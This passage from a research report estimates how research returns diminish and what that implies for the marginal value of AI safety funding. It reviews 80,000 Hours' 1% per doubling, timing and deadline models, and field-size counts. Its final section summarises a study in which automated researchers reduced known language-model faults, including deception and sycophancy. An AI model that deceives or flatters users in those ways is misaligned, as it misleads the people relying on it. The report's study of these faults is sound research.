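| Cotton, 1969–2009 | 11 times | 3.8 times | 32% |
| Wheat, 1969–2009 | 6.1 times | 12 times | 61% |
| New drugs, 1970–2014 | 9 times | 5 times | 40% |
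| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1 times | 5.3 times | 51% |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 5.9 times | 8.2 times | 56% |
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5 times | 1.2 times | 10% |
| US economy, 1930s–2000s | 23 times | 41 times | 56% |

Most of the results are within about ten percentage points of the predicted 50%, but some depend heavily on the dates or on which research is included. The productivity of drug research had fallen elevenfold by 2007, before a recovery reduced the overall fall to fivefold. Cotton-Barratt also warns that a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the only reason drug approvals have not kept pace with spending. In cotton research, including work on crop protection turns the fall in productivity into a rise.

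The average for all cancers hides the fact that research productivity rose until the mid-1980s and then fell. Between 1985 and 2006, the years of life saved per 100,000 people by each published clinical trial fell from more than eight to just over one. Bloom and colleagues suggest that in some areas ideas may become easier to find before they become harder.

### How the unit of output shapes the curve

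Bloom and colleagues' results agree with the law partly because of how they measured output. In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and Applied Divinity Studies recalculated the chip figures, assuming that each idea adds a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage. On that assumption, research productivity rises about 64,000-fold instead of falling 18-fold.

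They also object that Bloom and colleagues chose units to suit the historical trend. Bloom and colleagues measured life expectancy in years gained instead of percentage growth because it had tended to rise in a straight line. When output is steady in the chosen unit, research productivity must halve each time research effort doubles. For example, counting only semiconductor research reduces the rise in chip researchers from 18-fold to eightfold, but productivity still halves with each doubling (own calculation).

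The steady percentage growth of chip density is still a real finding, and Guzey and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that the effort needed for each doubling stayed constant. Their criticism applies to comparisons across fields that use different units. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their definition of an idea for convenience, and that a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

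A model that Bloom and colleagues discuss makes the role of the unit explicit. If A is the level of technology and S is the number of researchers, then

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S,

where α is a constant and β measures how quickly further growth becomes harder. Adding up this growth over time shows that A^β becomes roughly proportional to all the research done so far. Each doubling of that total therefore multiplies A by 2^(1/β) (own calculation).

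Bloom and colleagues put β at 0.2 for chips, so each doubling of total research would multiply transistor density by 32. For the US economy, where β is 3.4, each doubling would raise productivity by about 23%. Returns are logarithmic in both cases if progress is measured in percentage terms. In absolute terms, however, each doubling would produce a larger gain than the one before, by a factor of 32 for chips and about 1.23 for the economy (own calculation).

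These estimates of β compare the average growth rates of research effort and output. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, classifies the simple ratio of two such growth rates as a rough estimate.

Later work suggests that the answer depends on which output is measured. Philippon (2022) found in *Additive Growth* that total factor productivity, the part of economic output that labour and capital do not explain, grows by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages. Combined with exponentially growing research, that pattern would mean logarithmic returns in absolute units as well. The finding is disputed, and a comment in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth* cites a reanalysis in which exponential curves fit longer periods better.

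In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) counted patents across 45 years of data on US firms. Patents per unit of research spending rose on average, whereas they would fall if patents followed logarithmic returns. Firms' average growth, after allowing for growth in their patents, declined.

Wagner-Döbler's study of mathematicians shows the same contrast within one discipline. First-rate contributors became a smaller share of the total, yet returns in new formulas, theorems and axioms were constant or increasing. Rescher (2009) generalizes this in *Quality Retardation*, arguing that the amount of information that meets a standard of quality grows more slowly the higher the standard is.

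For choosing between problems, the relevant unit is the good done, because k is a share of the problem solved. Patents and doublings of chip density don't each represent a fixed amount of good. Years of life saved come closest among these records. The four records that use years of life saved or count new drugs show falls of 10% to 56% per doubling. This is good evidence that returns often diminish, but much weaker evidence that they diminish logarithmically.

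### Does alignment research meet the conditions?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. It contains many separate questions, and their difficulty probably varies widely, as the law requires. The field is less likely to meet the law's other conditions.

Alignment is a young field, and the law is least reliable in young fields. If alignment follows the square-root pattern that Wagner-Döbler found in the early phases of mathematics and physics, a tenfold increase in resources would reduce the value of an extra dollar to about a third of what it was, rather than the tenth that logarithmic returns imply (own calculation). Estimates based on logarithmic returns would then undervalue additional money in a field that is expanding quickly. But two nineteenth-century disciplines, measured by their leading contributors, are weak evidence for how alignment will develop.

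A field's problems may also depend on one another. A method for detecting that an AI system is deceiving its users is worth more if researchers can also correct the behaviour, and they need detection to tell whether the correction worked. Suppose that in Cotton-Barratt's field of 100 problems, each useful safety measure needs solutions to five problems picked at random. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, about 4% of the measures work after 250 units of resources, 12% after 500, 32% after 1,000 and 73% after 2,000 (own calculation). The number of problems solved rises logarithmically, but each doubling of resources adds at least twice as much benefit as the one before.

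The list of problems may not be fixed either. New kinds of AI system may create new problems, including easy ones. This would keep the value of extra work higher than the model predicts, but it would also make the whole problem larger.

One result in a field may be worth more than all the others combined. For such cases, Cotton-Barratt recommends the single-problem model, or a hybrid of it and the whole-field model. Actual progress would then not be logarithmic, even if expected returns were.

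It would also be hard to estimate k from the field's own record. The number of papers might grow as fast as the number of researchers, while the number of major results grows much more slowly. Neither count would measure how far the risk had fallen, and a steady flow of smaller results would give little indication of how close researchers were to the one that mattered most.

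## What figures have been used for AI safety?

The track record of alignment research gives little guidance on k, so anyone who needs a value has to choose one. 80,000 Hours chose 1% in 2017. Robert Wiblin, who wrote its profile of AI risk that year, scored the problem as follows.

| Factor | Score | Estimate behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 15 out of 16 | 1–10% risk of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within 100 years |
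| Neglectedness | 8 out of 12 | $10 million of funding a year |
| Solvability | 4 out of 8 | Doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1% |

The 1% is a share of the risk, not a percentage point. If the risk is 10%, doubling the effort would reduce it to 9.9%.

### What the scores imply for one person or $1 million

The three scores add up to 27. The 80,000 Hours scoring guide equates a total of 28 with each extra person reducing existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, and each point represents a factor of about 3.2. A total of 27 therefore implies that one extra person reduces the risk by about 0.0003 percentage points, or roughly 1 in 300,000 (own calculation).

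The inputs give the same answer. A scale score of 15 is midway between the scores for a 1% risk and a 10% risk, so on a logarithmic scale it corresponds to a risk of about 3.2%. Wiblin counted fewer than 100 people working on the problem, so one more adds about 1% to the effort. If doubling the effort solves 1% of the problem, that person solves about 0.01% of it, and 0.01% of 3.2% is about 0.0003%.

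Using 3.2% to represent the range from 1% to 10% makes a small difference. Treating every figure in that range as equally likely would give an average of 5.5% and a result 1.7 times as large. 80,000 Hours calls its conversions "extremely approximate" and prefers to use the scores to compare problems.

The next table gives the equivalent figures for money, with k at 1% (own calculation). The two risks are the ends of Wiblin's range.

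| | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk cut by an extra $1m, at $10m a year | 0.0014 points | 0.014 points |
| Risk cut by an extra $1m, at $100m a year | 0.00014 points | 0.0014 points |
| Cost of cutting risk by 0.01 points, at $10m a year | $10m | $0.7m |
| Cost of cutting risk by 0.01 points, at $100m a year | $100m | $7m |

These figures depend on the level of risk as much as on k. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, 80,000 Hours' 2025 profile, cites a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% on average. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, put it at 0.38%. Lowering the assumed risk from 10% to 0.38% divides the estimated benefit of every dollar by about 26.

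The costs in the table are also based on a single payment. 80,000 Hours' rubric measures spending per year, so a doubling could instead mean an extra $10 million or $100 million every year until the danger has passed. If the higher spending had to continue for 20 years, every cost would be 20 times as large.

Converting between money and people is also difficult. The rubric gives a field with $10 million a year the same neglectedness score as one with 100 full-time staff, which makes one person equivalent to $100,000 a year. But Wiblin reported a surplus of funding and a shortage of researchers. In 2017, a capable researcher was probably worth more to the field than an extra $100,000, so an estimate per dollar could not simply be used as an estimate per person.

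### The same 1% at ten times the budget

80,000 Hours later raised its estimates of the risk to about 10% and of funding to about $100 million a year, but it still expected that doubling the effort would reduce the most serious risks by around 1%. These figures come from an undated summary written after the 2017 profile. A respondent called Ben quoted it on the Effective Altruism Forum when OmariZi asked why 80,000 Hours ranked some problems above others with similar ratings. 80,000 Hours described progress on AI risk as "moderately tractable" and added that it was highly uncertain.

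On the rubric, these figures correspond to scores of 16 for scale, 6 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability. The total is 26, one point lower than in 2017 (own calculation). The larger budget lowers the total by two points, and the higher estimate of the risk raises it by one.

Logarithmic returns require k to stay the same when funding rises tenfold. Under linear returns, k would have risen from 1% to 10%, and an extra $1 million would have cut a 10% risk by 0.01 percentage points at either budget. Under logarithmic returns, the cut falls from 0.014 to 0.0014 percentage points (own calculation). By keeping k at 1%, 80,000 Hours accepted that each extra dollar would reduce a given level of risk by about a tenth as much as before.

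Nobody had measured k at either budget, so this doesn't show that returns were logarithmic. The effect would also have been too small to notice. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so at 1% per doubling it would reduce a 10% risk to about 9.7% (own calculation). Meanwhile, 80,000 Hours' estimate of the risk moved from 1–10% to about 10%, for reasons unrelated to k.

The value of k had little influence on the ranking that OmariZi asked about. Ben said that 80,000 Hours rated AI and factory farming similarly for neglectedness and solvability. The difference came from scale, where he put AI 100 to 1,000 times higher. The factory farming summary, which he also quoted, gave no percentage for a doubling of effort. If two problems have the same k, k cancels out of the comparison. It matters only for estimating how much an extra dollar achieves, or for comparing AI with a problem that has a different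 k.

By 2022, 80,000 Hours estimated that about 300 people were working to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. That August it released a new profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022). Benjamin Hilton described the profile as primarily his own view, although two senior colleagues broadly agreed with its conclusions.

80,000 Hours' 2025 profile, *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, no longer includes a percentage per doubling in its case for tractability. Instead, it lists promising research and policy approaches and acknowledges that some people think progress is virtually impossible without stopping AI development. It cites a count of 1,100 people working on AI safety in 2025 and gives 80,000 Hours' own estimate that a few thousand people are working on major AI risks.

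Applying the old 1% to these larger workforces would give the following results, for a constant risk of 10% (own calculation). The last row uses 3,000 for "a few thousand".

| People working on the problem | Risk cut by one more person | Share of the problem solved since there were 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0014 points | 0% |
| 300 | 0.0005 points | 1.6% |
| 1,100 | 0.00013 points | 3.5% |
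| 3,000 | 0.00005 points | 4.9% |

The figure in the first row is higher than the 0.0003 points implied by the 2017 scores because it is based on a 10% risk instead of 3.2% and on the exact slope of the logarithmic curve. On these assumptions, a field that grew thirtyfold would have removed only about a twentieth of the problem.

### Where the 1% came from

80,000 Hours seems never to have published a derivation of the 1%. The figure was probably a judgement call, like most of the organisation's solvability scores for problems that need new techniques. Wiblin and his colleagues spoke to researchers and funders, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Jan Leike, then at the AI company DeepMind, but Wiblin didn't attribute the 1% to any of them. He also wrote that nobody knew how hard the problem was, and that progress might be fast or slow.

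The figure of around 1% matches a standard example that 80,000 Hours gave when it redefined solvability in February 2017. It explained that doubling the resources for a problem might reduce the damage by 10–100% where progress is easy, but solve only an additional 1% of the problem where progress is slow. A score of 4 therefore placed AI risk among the problems where progress is slow. The rubric lists only tenfold steps, from 0.01% to 100%, so "around 1%" may mean little more than that 10% seemed too high and 0.1% too low.

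Wiblin was more optimistic in his text than in his score. He expected "quite rapid progress early on", because so few people had worked on the problem and the easiest discoveries were still available. He also thought that recent investment had already produced significant results. He reported that spending had risen from $3 million in 2015 to $9 million in 2017. But if each doubling solves 1% of the problem, that increase would have solved only 1.6% of it (own calculation).

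The two can be reconciled if Wiblin meant that progress was rapid per dollar rather than as a share of the problem. With a budget of only $10 million, each dollar achieves a lot even if k is low. But neglectedness already accounts for that advantage, so the advantage can't also be a reason to raise k. If Wiblin instead meant that early doublings solve more of the problem than later ones, then k was higher than 1% in 2017 and would have fallen as the field grew.

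80,000 Hours ranked AI risk highly before it put a percentage on solvability. In 2016 it concluded that AI risk was over a thousand times more promising than health in developing countries, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*. According to a description in the forum discussion *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, the organisation now reviews its views on the most pressing problems by regularly surveying specialists and general advisers who share its values, and by appointing one person to gather opinions and settle the list. That process could catch an implausible ranking, but it doesn't require anyone to estimate k.

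In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, makes a recent version of the case without giving a figure per doubling. He says it is much harder to know whether work is reducing AI risk than whether it is helping with global health, pandemics or factory farming, but he thinks many research projects seem likely to help at least a bit. He estimates that AI work is plausibly 100 times more effective than global health work, based on the scale of the risk and on AI receiving under 1% as much investment. This argument works only if k is roughly similar for AI risk and global health, or if any difference is small compared with the other factors.

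Todd also points out that a one-percentage-point cut in a risk that could kill everyone is equivalent to saving about 80 million lives. Combined with 80,000 Hours' later figures, this implies that when annual spending is $100 million, an extra $1 million would save about 115,000 lives in expectation, at roughly $9 each, or $170 each if the spending had to continue for 20 years (own calculation). GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500. So k could be far below 1% and AI safety would still look cheaper per life saved than global health, provided the risk is 10% and extra work does more good than harm.

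### A 5% figure, and the chance of doing harm

In 2026, a first-year student at the University of Pennsylvania used a higher figure in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, assuming that each doubling of cumulative research reduces the risk from AI by 5%. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had suggested a range of 5–10%, and the student used the lower end. The student wrote that this was the input they were least confident about and that nobody had measured it.

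This 5% is not directly comparable with 80,000 Hours' 1%, because it refers to a doubling of cumulative effort and the 1% refers to a doubling of yearly effort. One researcher-year adds about 1/1,100 to the yearly effort of a field with 1,100 people, but only about 1/15,000 to the student's cumulative total of about 15,000 researcher-years. Taken at face value, the 5% figure therefore gives a year's work only about a third of the effect that the 1% figure does (own calculation). A value of k needs to be labelled as referring to either yearly or cumulative effort.

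To estimate the value of a career, the student assumed that a new graduate would have 3.6 years before artificial general intelligence arrived. Because junior researchers tend to produce less, the student counted this as 1.7 years of work by an average researcher. The student also assumed a 0.75% risk of catastrophe, 90 billion present and future people at stake, and a 30% chance that nobody equally good would otherwise have filled the job. From these figures, the student estimated that the career was equivalent to donating $13.6 million to GiveWell's charities, or about $5.1 million a year.

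The result is unreliable even if its assumptions hold. Multiplying the stated inputs gives about $9 million for the whole career, not $13.6 million (own calculation). The benefit is also proportional to k, so lowering k from 5% to 3% should alone reduce the yearly figure only to about $3.1 million, not to the $1 million the student reported.

An error in the level of risk made a larger difference. The student had attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a forecasting group, but a member of the group pointed out that its 2022 estimate was 25%. Using that figure would multiply the value of the career by 33. In a correction on 18 May 2026, the student warned that other numbers were probably wrong too, and endorsed the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The student had relied heavily on Claude, an AI model, for the post's calculations and literature search.

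Readers of the post raised the more basic objection that safety research might increase the risk. One argued that much past work had made AI easier to commercialise and so sped up its development. The student suggested representing this as a 90% chance that each doubling reduces the risk by 10%, and a 10% chance that it increases the risk by 10%. The expected value of k is then 8%. With a 40% chance of harm it would be 2%, and with more than 50% it would be negative (own calculation).

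80,000 Hours' rubric cannot represent a negative k, since its lowest score stands for solving 0.01% of the problem. Wiblin did warn, however, that strategy and policy work could easily do more harm than good, for example by encouraging an arms race.

Another commenter pointed out that the cross-cause model built by the research organisation Rethink Priorities includes this possibility directly. According to the commenter, its default settings give a small project on AI misalignment a 96.4% chance of having no effect. If the project does have an effect, it has a 70% chance of being good. The project therefore has a 2.5% chance of helping and a 1.1% chance of doing harm (own calculation). The commenter said that a bad outcome raises the probability of extinction by 30%.

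These settings describe only one project. They don't specify what a second or a hundredth project would achieve, so they are compatible with logarithmic returns and many other curves.

### A price for reducing risk

Other estimates start from how much a reduction in risk is worth. Linch Zhang asked in *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021) how much effective altruists should be willing to spend to reduce existential risk by 0.01 percentage points, and gave his own answer in steps.

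| Cost of cutting existential risk by 0.01 points | Zhang's view in 2021 |
|---|---|
| About $100 million | Fund it, if the estimate is robust |
| About $300 million | Lean towards funding it, if the grant is urgent |
| About $1 billion | Lean weakly against funding it for now, but pay for research and early work |
| Far above $10 billion | Don't fund it |

Zhang worked backwards to a price from one project, which he did not name. Funders had changed their minds about it over a few years without learning anything important about the project itself. He then adjusted the price because he might have been too optimistic about how much risk the project would remove, and because the field might receive more money later. A friend of his divided all the available funds by the remaining existential risk, applied a discount for the difference between average and marginal projects, and got a similar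 but slightly lower figure.

The threshold covers existential risk from every source, so it contains no estimate of how tractable AI safety is. When a reader asked whether Zhang would also pay $100,000 for a thousandth of the reduction, he said yes, as long as the estimate was robust. For small projects, his price is therefore proportional to the reduction in risk. It doesn't describe how the cost of reducing risk would change as a field grew. Zhang confirmed that he meant willingness to spend at the margin, not an assessment of what past spending had achieved.

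Zhang's figures can't confirm or refute a k of 1%, because a threshold is the most that a funder should pay, and the actual cost could be much lower. With a 10% risk and a budget of $100 million a year, a k of 1% implies a cost of $7 million for each reduction in risk of 0.01 percentage points, far below Zhang's threshold. If the extra spending has to continue for 20 years, the cost is about $144 million, which falls between his first two steps (own calculation).

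In September 2022 Zhang added that his figures were "relatively off-the-cuff" and that he saw more reasons to raise them than lower them. He worried that people would rely on them too much in other work. He had noticed that others independently arrived at similar numbers. This agreement is weak evidence, because everyone was estimating a price with no record of results to check it against.

The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building organisation, commissioned cost-effectiveness models that estimate how much research a programme adds, but not how much that research reduces risk. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a prize competition, a workshop and a social event for machine-learning professionals. A companion report, *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, covers a fellowship, an undergraduate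 course, a university student group and research stipends. Both reports measure benefits in "quality-adjusted research years".

With this unit, a funder can compare a workshop with a student course without choosing a value of k, because any value would affect both in the same way. But to choose between the workshop and a vaccine programme, a funder needs to know how much a research year reduces the risk. If k is 1%, the risk is 10% and 1,100 people work in the field, an additional research year cuts the risk by about 0.00013 percentage points. If k is 0.1%, the cut is a tenth of that (own calculation).

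## Which effort should be counted, and up to when?

Under logarithmic returns, the estimated marginal value of resources is k divided by R, the resources going to the problem. R can mean this year's spending, all spending so far, or all spending up to the time the danger arrives. In a young, growing field these amounts can easily differ by a factor of ten or more, so the estimated value of an extra dollar depends heavily on which one is used.

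### What a deadline does to the calculation

In the threshold model, people solve a problem once the total resources they have spent on it reach an unknown amount D. If a solution is worthless once dangerous AI has arrived, the total to count is T, everything people will have spent by then. An extra dollar raises this total to T + 1, so it matters only if D lies between T and T + 1. If D is lower, the others would have found the solution in time without the extra dollar, and if D is higher, everyone fails even with it.

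Under a log-uniform prior with an upper limit y, and after z dollars have failed to produce a solution,

extra chance of success by the deadline = 1 / (T ln(y/z)).

Past spending, z, appears only inside the logarithm. The date when the extra dollar is spent doesn't appear, provided that date is before the deadline and the dollar doesn't change what others spend.

For example, suppose the field has spent $100 million so far, y is $1 trillion, and total spending will reach $10 billion by the deadline. An extra $1 million then raises the chance of success by about 0.001 percentage points. Using the $100 million already spent as R would give 0.11 points, a hundred times too high (own calculation).

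Nobody knows T, and using its average is a mistake because the value of a dollar depends on 1/T. If the total is equally likely to be $1 billion or $19 billion, the average is $10 billion, but an extra dollar is worth about five times what it would be if the total were certain to be $10 billion (own calculation). Most of the value comes from scenarios in which little work gets done.

*How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models a funder who decides once a decade how much to spend on research and how much to invest. In the model, humanity goes extinct if the amount of research is below a threshold when AGI arrives. Waiting lets the money grow, but AGI may arrive before the funder has spent it.

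### When someone will solve the problem anyway

Without a deadline, the main benefit of an extra dollar is an earlier solution. The formula kB/z, which divides by all past spending, comes from Cotton-Barratt's analysis of a single funder. He did not think this was generally the right perspective for choosing a cause, because other people usually fund the same problem. For cases with other funders, he assumed "unresponsive funding", meaning that their future spending stays the same whatever the new donor does.

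Suppose others would solve the problem during a year when they spend $500 million on it. An extra $1 million today replaces one five-hundredth of that year's work, so the solution arrives about 17 hours sooner (own calculation). In this case, the relevant R is the yearly budget when the problem is solved.

Cotton-Barratt averaged over the possible years, assuming steady growth in funding and a log-uniform prior. Faster growth makes an early solution more likely, but it also makes today's dollar a smaller part of the budget when the solution comes. These two effects cancel, which leaves approximately

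value of an extra dollar = pB / (R(0) ln(y/z)),

where R(0) is this year's spending, B is the benefit of having the solution for a year, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. For nuclear fusion he tried $5 billion of yearly spending, a yearly benefit of $1,000 billion and a 50% chance of success before resources had grown a hundredfold. Each extra dollar would then produce about $22 of benefit.

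This formula justifies dividing by current yearly spending, as 80,000 Hours does, but only for problems where a late solution is still useful. If AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, a solution that misses the deadline has no value, so it is better to count the total effort expected by then.

### Why early deadlines can deserve more work

An early deadline leaves less time for others to contribute, so T is smaller and each dollar achieves more. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used this to compare safety work done in case AI comes "soon" (within 20 years) with work done in case it comes "later" (in 20 to 70 years). By AI he meant roughly human-level general intelligence. He multiplied three ratios, using estimates he collected from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute.

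| Ratio | Median estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI comes soon ÷ chance that it comes later | 0.22 | 0.17–1.7 |
| Relevance of today's work if AI comes soon ÷ its relevance if AI comes later | 1.5 | 0.5–3 |
| Total resources by the deadline if AI comes later ÷ total if it comes soon | 10 | 1.4–30 |

The medians multiply to 3.3, so extra work aimed at early arrival came out about three times as valuable, even though the researchers thought early arrival much less likely. But the inputs are very uncertain. Multiplying all the lowest estimates gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153 (own calculation).

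Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that attention to a problem attracts more attention from other people. Someone who raises the total work done so far by 1% may then keep it 1% higher at every later date. Under logarithmic returns, a 1% increase has the same value whenever the deadline falls, so the relevant R is past work. His colleagues' median estimate was that the later problem had received three times as much work as the early one. Work on early arrival was then worth 0.66 times as much as work on later arrival.

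He expected the truth to lie between these two models and took them as weak support for more work on early arrival. He also warned that the result depended considerably on the logarithmic assumption. If marginal value instead fell with the square root of resources, the tenfold difference in resources would change marginal value by a factor of only 3.2, and the two kinds of work would be about equally valuable on the median estimates (own calculation).

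### Some effort counts for more than its cost

So far this report has counted every dollar equally, regardless of when it was spent. In his 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that timing can raise or lower the value of work by a factor of ten. Specific research done early may address the wrong risk, use the wrong approach, or duplicate what others would have done anyway. He thought it plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later.

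Work that redirects the field, improves people's skills or recruits others is more valuable when done early. Ord suggested that an hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. In the example with a $10 billion total, a dollar that brings in $100 of later research does as much as a dollar of direct research would if the total were only $100 million. Recruitment can therefore offset the entire hundredfold fall in marginal value, if the recruits arrive before the deadline (own calculation).

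Ord recommended focusing on this kind of preparation for the next decade and leaving more of the specific research until later. That decade has passed, and his advice rested partly on a survey in which the median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040. In a more recent essay, *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody can predict precisely when AI will transform the world, and that the field should choose its mix of work with that uncertainty in mind.

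*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) combines several of these effects in one model. In the model, a single funder controls all the money and divides it between research and influence over AI developers. The funder's preparedness depends on both, and the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness. In most scenarios, the funder should spend between 5% and 35% of its capital each year, compared with an actual rate of at most 3%.

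Two features of their model make a simple running total misleading:

- Old work loses value. On their estimates, about 74% of a stock of research is still useful after ten years, but only 8% of a stock of influence is (own calculation).
- Money spent all at once achieves less. Doubling a year's research spending raises that year's output by only 23%, so spending $100 million in each of ten years produces about five times as much research as spending $1 billion in one year (own calculation, ignoring the loss of value over time).

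These inputs are rough. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, and sometimes no more.

Their funding estimates also show how quickly an expected total can change. They put past spending on AI risk at about $365 million. For future spending, they assumed that roughly 15% of the $32.3 billion held by donors associated with effective altruism would go to AI risk. More than half of the $32.3 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed a few weeks later. Without his money, the expected total falls from about $5.2 billion to $2.7 billion. In the threshold model, that roughly doubles the value of everyone else's next dollar, although past spending and this year's spending have not changed (own calculation, ignoring investment returns).

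Cook and Corlouer considered research paid for by others to be the biggest weakness of their model. They argued that the funder can ignore this research if there is little of it, and that the funder's own schedule hardly matters if there is a great deal.

### Direct and indirect effort

80,000 Hours counts only direct effort in R. It leaves out indirect effort, which is work done for other reasons that also helps, such as an AI company making its products more reliable because customers demand it. 80,000 Hours responds to the worry that this undercounts R by saying that a lower k corrects for it. If indirect effort is large, doubling direct effort will solve a smaller share of the problem, so the solvability score should be lower.

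This works for estimating the effect of the next dollar. Suppose a problem receives $100 million of direct effort and $900 million of indirect effort, and that doubling the whole $1 billion would solve 10% of the problem. Doubling only the direct effort raises total effort by a tenth and solves 1.4% of the problem. An estimate that uses $100 million for R and 1.4% for k is therefore close to one that uses $1 billion and 10%.

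The correction fails for larger increases, because k for direct effort doesn't stay at 1.4% (own calculation).

| Direct effort | Total effort | Share of the problem solved |
|---|---|---|
| $100m to $200m | $1.0bn to $1.1bn | 1.4% |
| $200m to $400m | $1.1bn to $1.3bn | 2.4% |
| $400m to $800m | $1.3bn to $1.7bn | 3.9% |
| $800m to $1.6bn | $1.7bn to $2.5bn | 5.6% |
| $1.6bn to $3.2bn | $2.5bn to $4.1bn | 7.1% |

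Returns to total effort are logarithmic in every row, but returns to direct effort begin close to linear. When direct spending rises tenfold, from $100 million to $1 billion, the value of an extra dollar falls by about half instead of nine-tenths. If a lot of indirect effort already exists, growth in the number of people who call their work AI safety is weak evidence that the field has become crowded.

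The correction also depends on the estimator lowering k. In this example, an estimator who takes 10% from a general rule of thumb and divides it by the $100 million of direct spending overstates the value of a dollar tenfold. This is an easy mistake with a broad problem, such as "making the arrival of advanced AI go well". The problem's scale includes the benefits of good regulation, secure data centres and reliable products, but the estimator may count only spending on researchers at a few specialised organisations.

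One remedy is to estimate how much of the risk the counted kind of work could remove with unlimited funding. If technical research could remove only 30% of the total risk, the scale should shrink to that 30%. The alternative is to keep the broad problem and count everything that helps with it. That can overstate the effort if it treats every hour of commercial testing as equal to an hour of research on catastrophic risks.

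### How large the field is now

The reference site Longterm Wiki divides the count of 1,100 full-time AI safety staff in 2025 into 600 technical and 500 non-technical. About 110 of them work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which leaves roughly 1,000 elsewhere (own calculation). The companies' share is probably too low, since the count includes no governance staff at Anthropic and nobody at xAI. The count also covers only organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses many academics. *Safety Research & Resources*, also a secondary source, cites 80,000 Hours' higher estimate of a few thousand as evidence of such gaps.

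Funding figures are less complete. Longterm Wiki puts philanthropic funding at $110–130 million in 2024, which excludes companies', governments' and universities' spending on their own work. If 3,000 people work on major AI risks, at an assumed cost of $200,000 each per year, the full annual cost would be $600 million, about five times the philanthropic total (own calculation).

According to *Safety Research & Resources*, staff numbers grow by about 25% a year. The next table applies that rate to the past and to the ten years after 2025, for both the narrow count and a broad count of 3,000 people (own calculation).

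| Effort counted | Narrow count, person-years | Broad count, person-years |
|---|---|---|
| In 2025 | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| All work up to 2025 | 5,500 | 15,000 |
| All work up to 2035, if growth continues | 51,000 | 140,000 |

The largest figure is about 127 times the smallest, so using the same k with both would give answers that differ by the same factor for one extra year of work.

The gap narrows when the person stays in the field. Someone who joins after 2025 and works until the end of 2035 adds ten person-years to the narrow total of 51,000, an increase of about 0.02%. Dividing one person by the 1,100 now in the field gives 0.09%, almost five times as much (own calculation). The yearly figure is too high because it treats the newcomer's share of the field as constant, when the field is expected to grow more than ninefold.

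### AI systems as researchers

The projection to 2035 counts only people. If AI systems can do safety research, total research effort could grow much faster than the workforce. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, using ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Chen and Kirchner were affiliated with Anthropic, and the automated researchers ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8.

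For each fault, five automated researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, and spent about 30 minutes training a small model on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five public benchmarks. The researchers shared their results and tried again. The rules barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model or using benchmark data. The rules also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the trained model's general abilities.

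Scores improved for all ten faults. The top method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas covering seven of the faults from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours. The automated search overtook the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the automated researchers from a human idea did not measurably change their performance.

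The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the automated result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which favours methods that scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore didn't treat the two results as directly comparable. They also noted that researchers at leading AI companies might have produced better ideas with more time and resources.

They ran a smaller test on a much more capable model. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker system, wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours its best attempt scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

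An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the cost of training the models, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. If an hour of each were equally useful, the same money would buy 37.5 times as much research, or 5.2 more doublings. Those doublings would solve about 5% of the problem at a constant k of 1%, and about half of it at 10% (own calculation). But the study measured progress on ten faults that researchers already knew how to score, and it is unknown what share of AI risk these represent.

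### What constant k implies for human work today

Suppose AI systems eventually make the total effort expected by the deadline 1,000 times larger (about ten doublings), and an hour of their work can replace an hour of a person's. A year of human research today then contributes a thousandth of what it would have contributed without AI labour, whatever the value of k.

That conclusion changes a lot if the AI labour might not be usable in time. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it comes too late or that nobody can safely rely on it. If that happens, total effort stays at its human level, and a year of human research keeps its full value. Averaged over both outcomes, the value of that year falls about tenfold rather than a thousandfold (own calculation). As with early deadlines, most of the value of work today comes from scenarios where little other work gets done.

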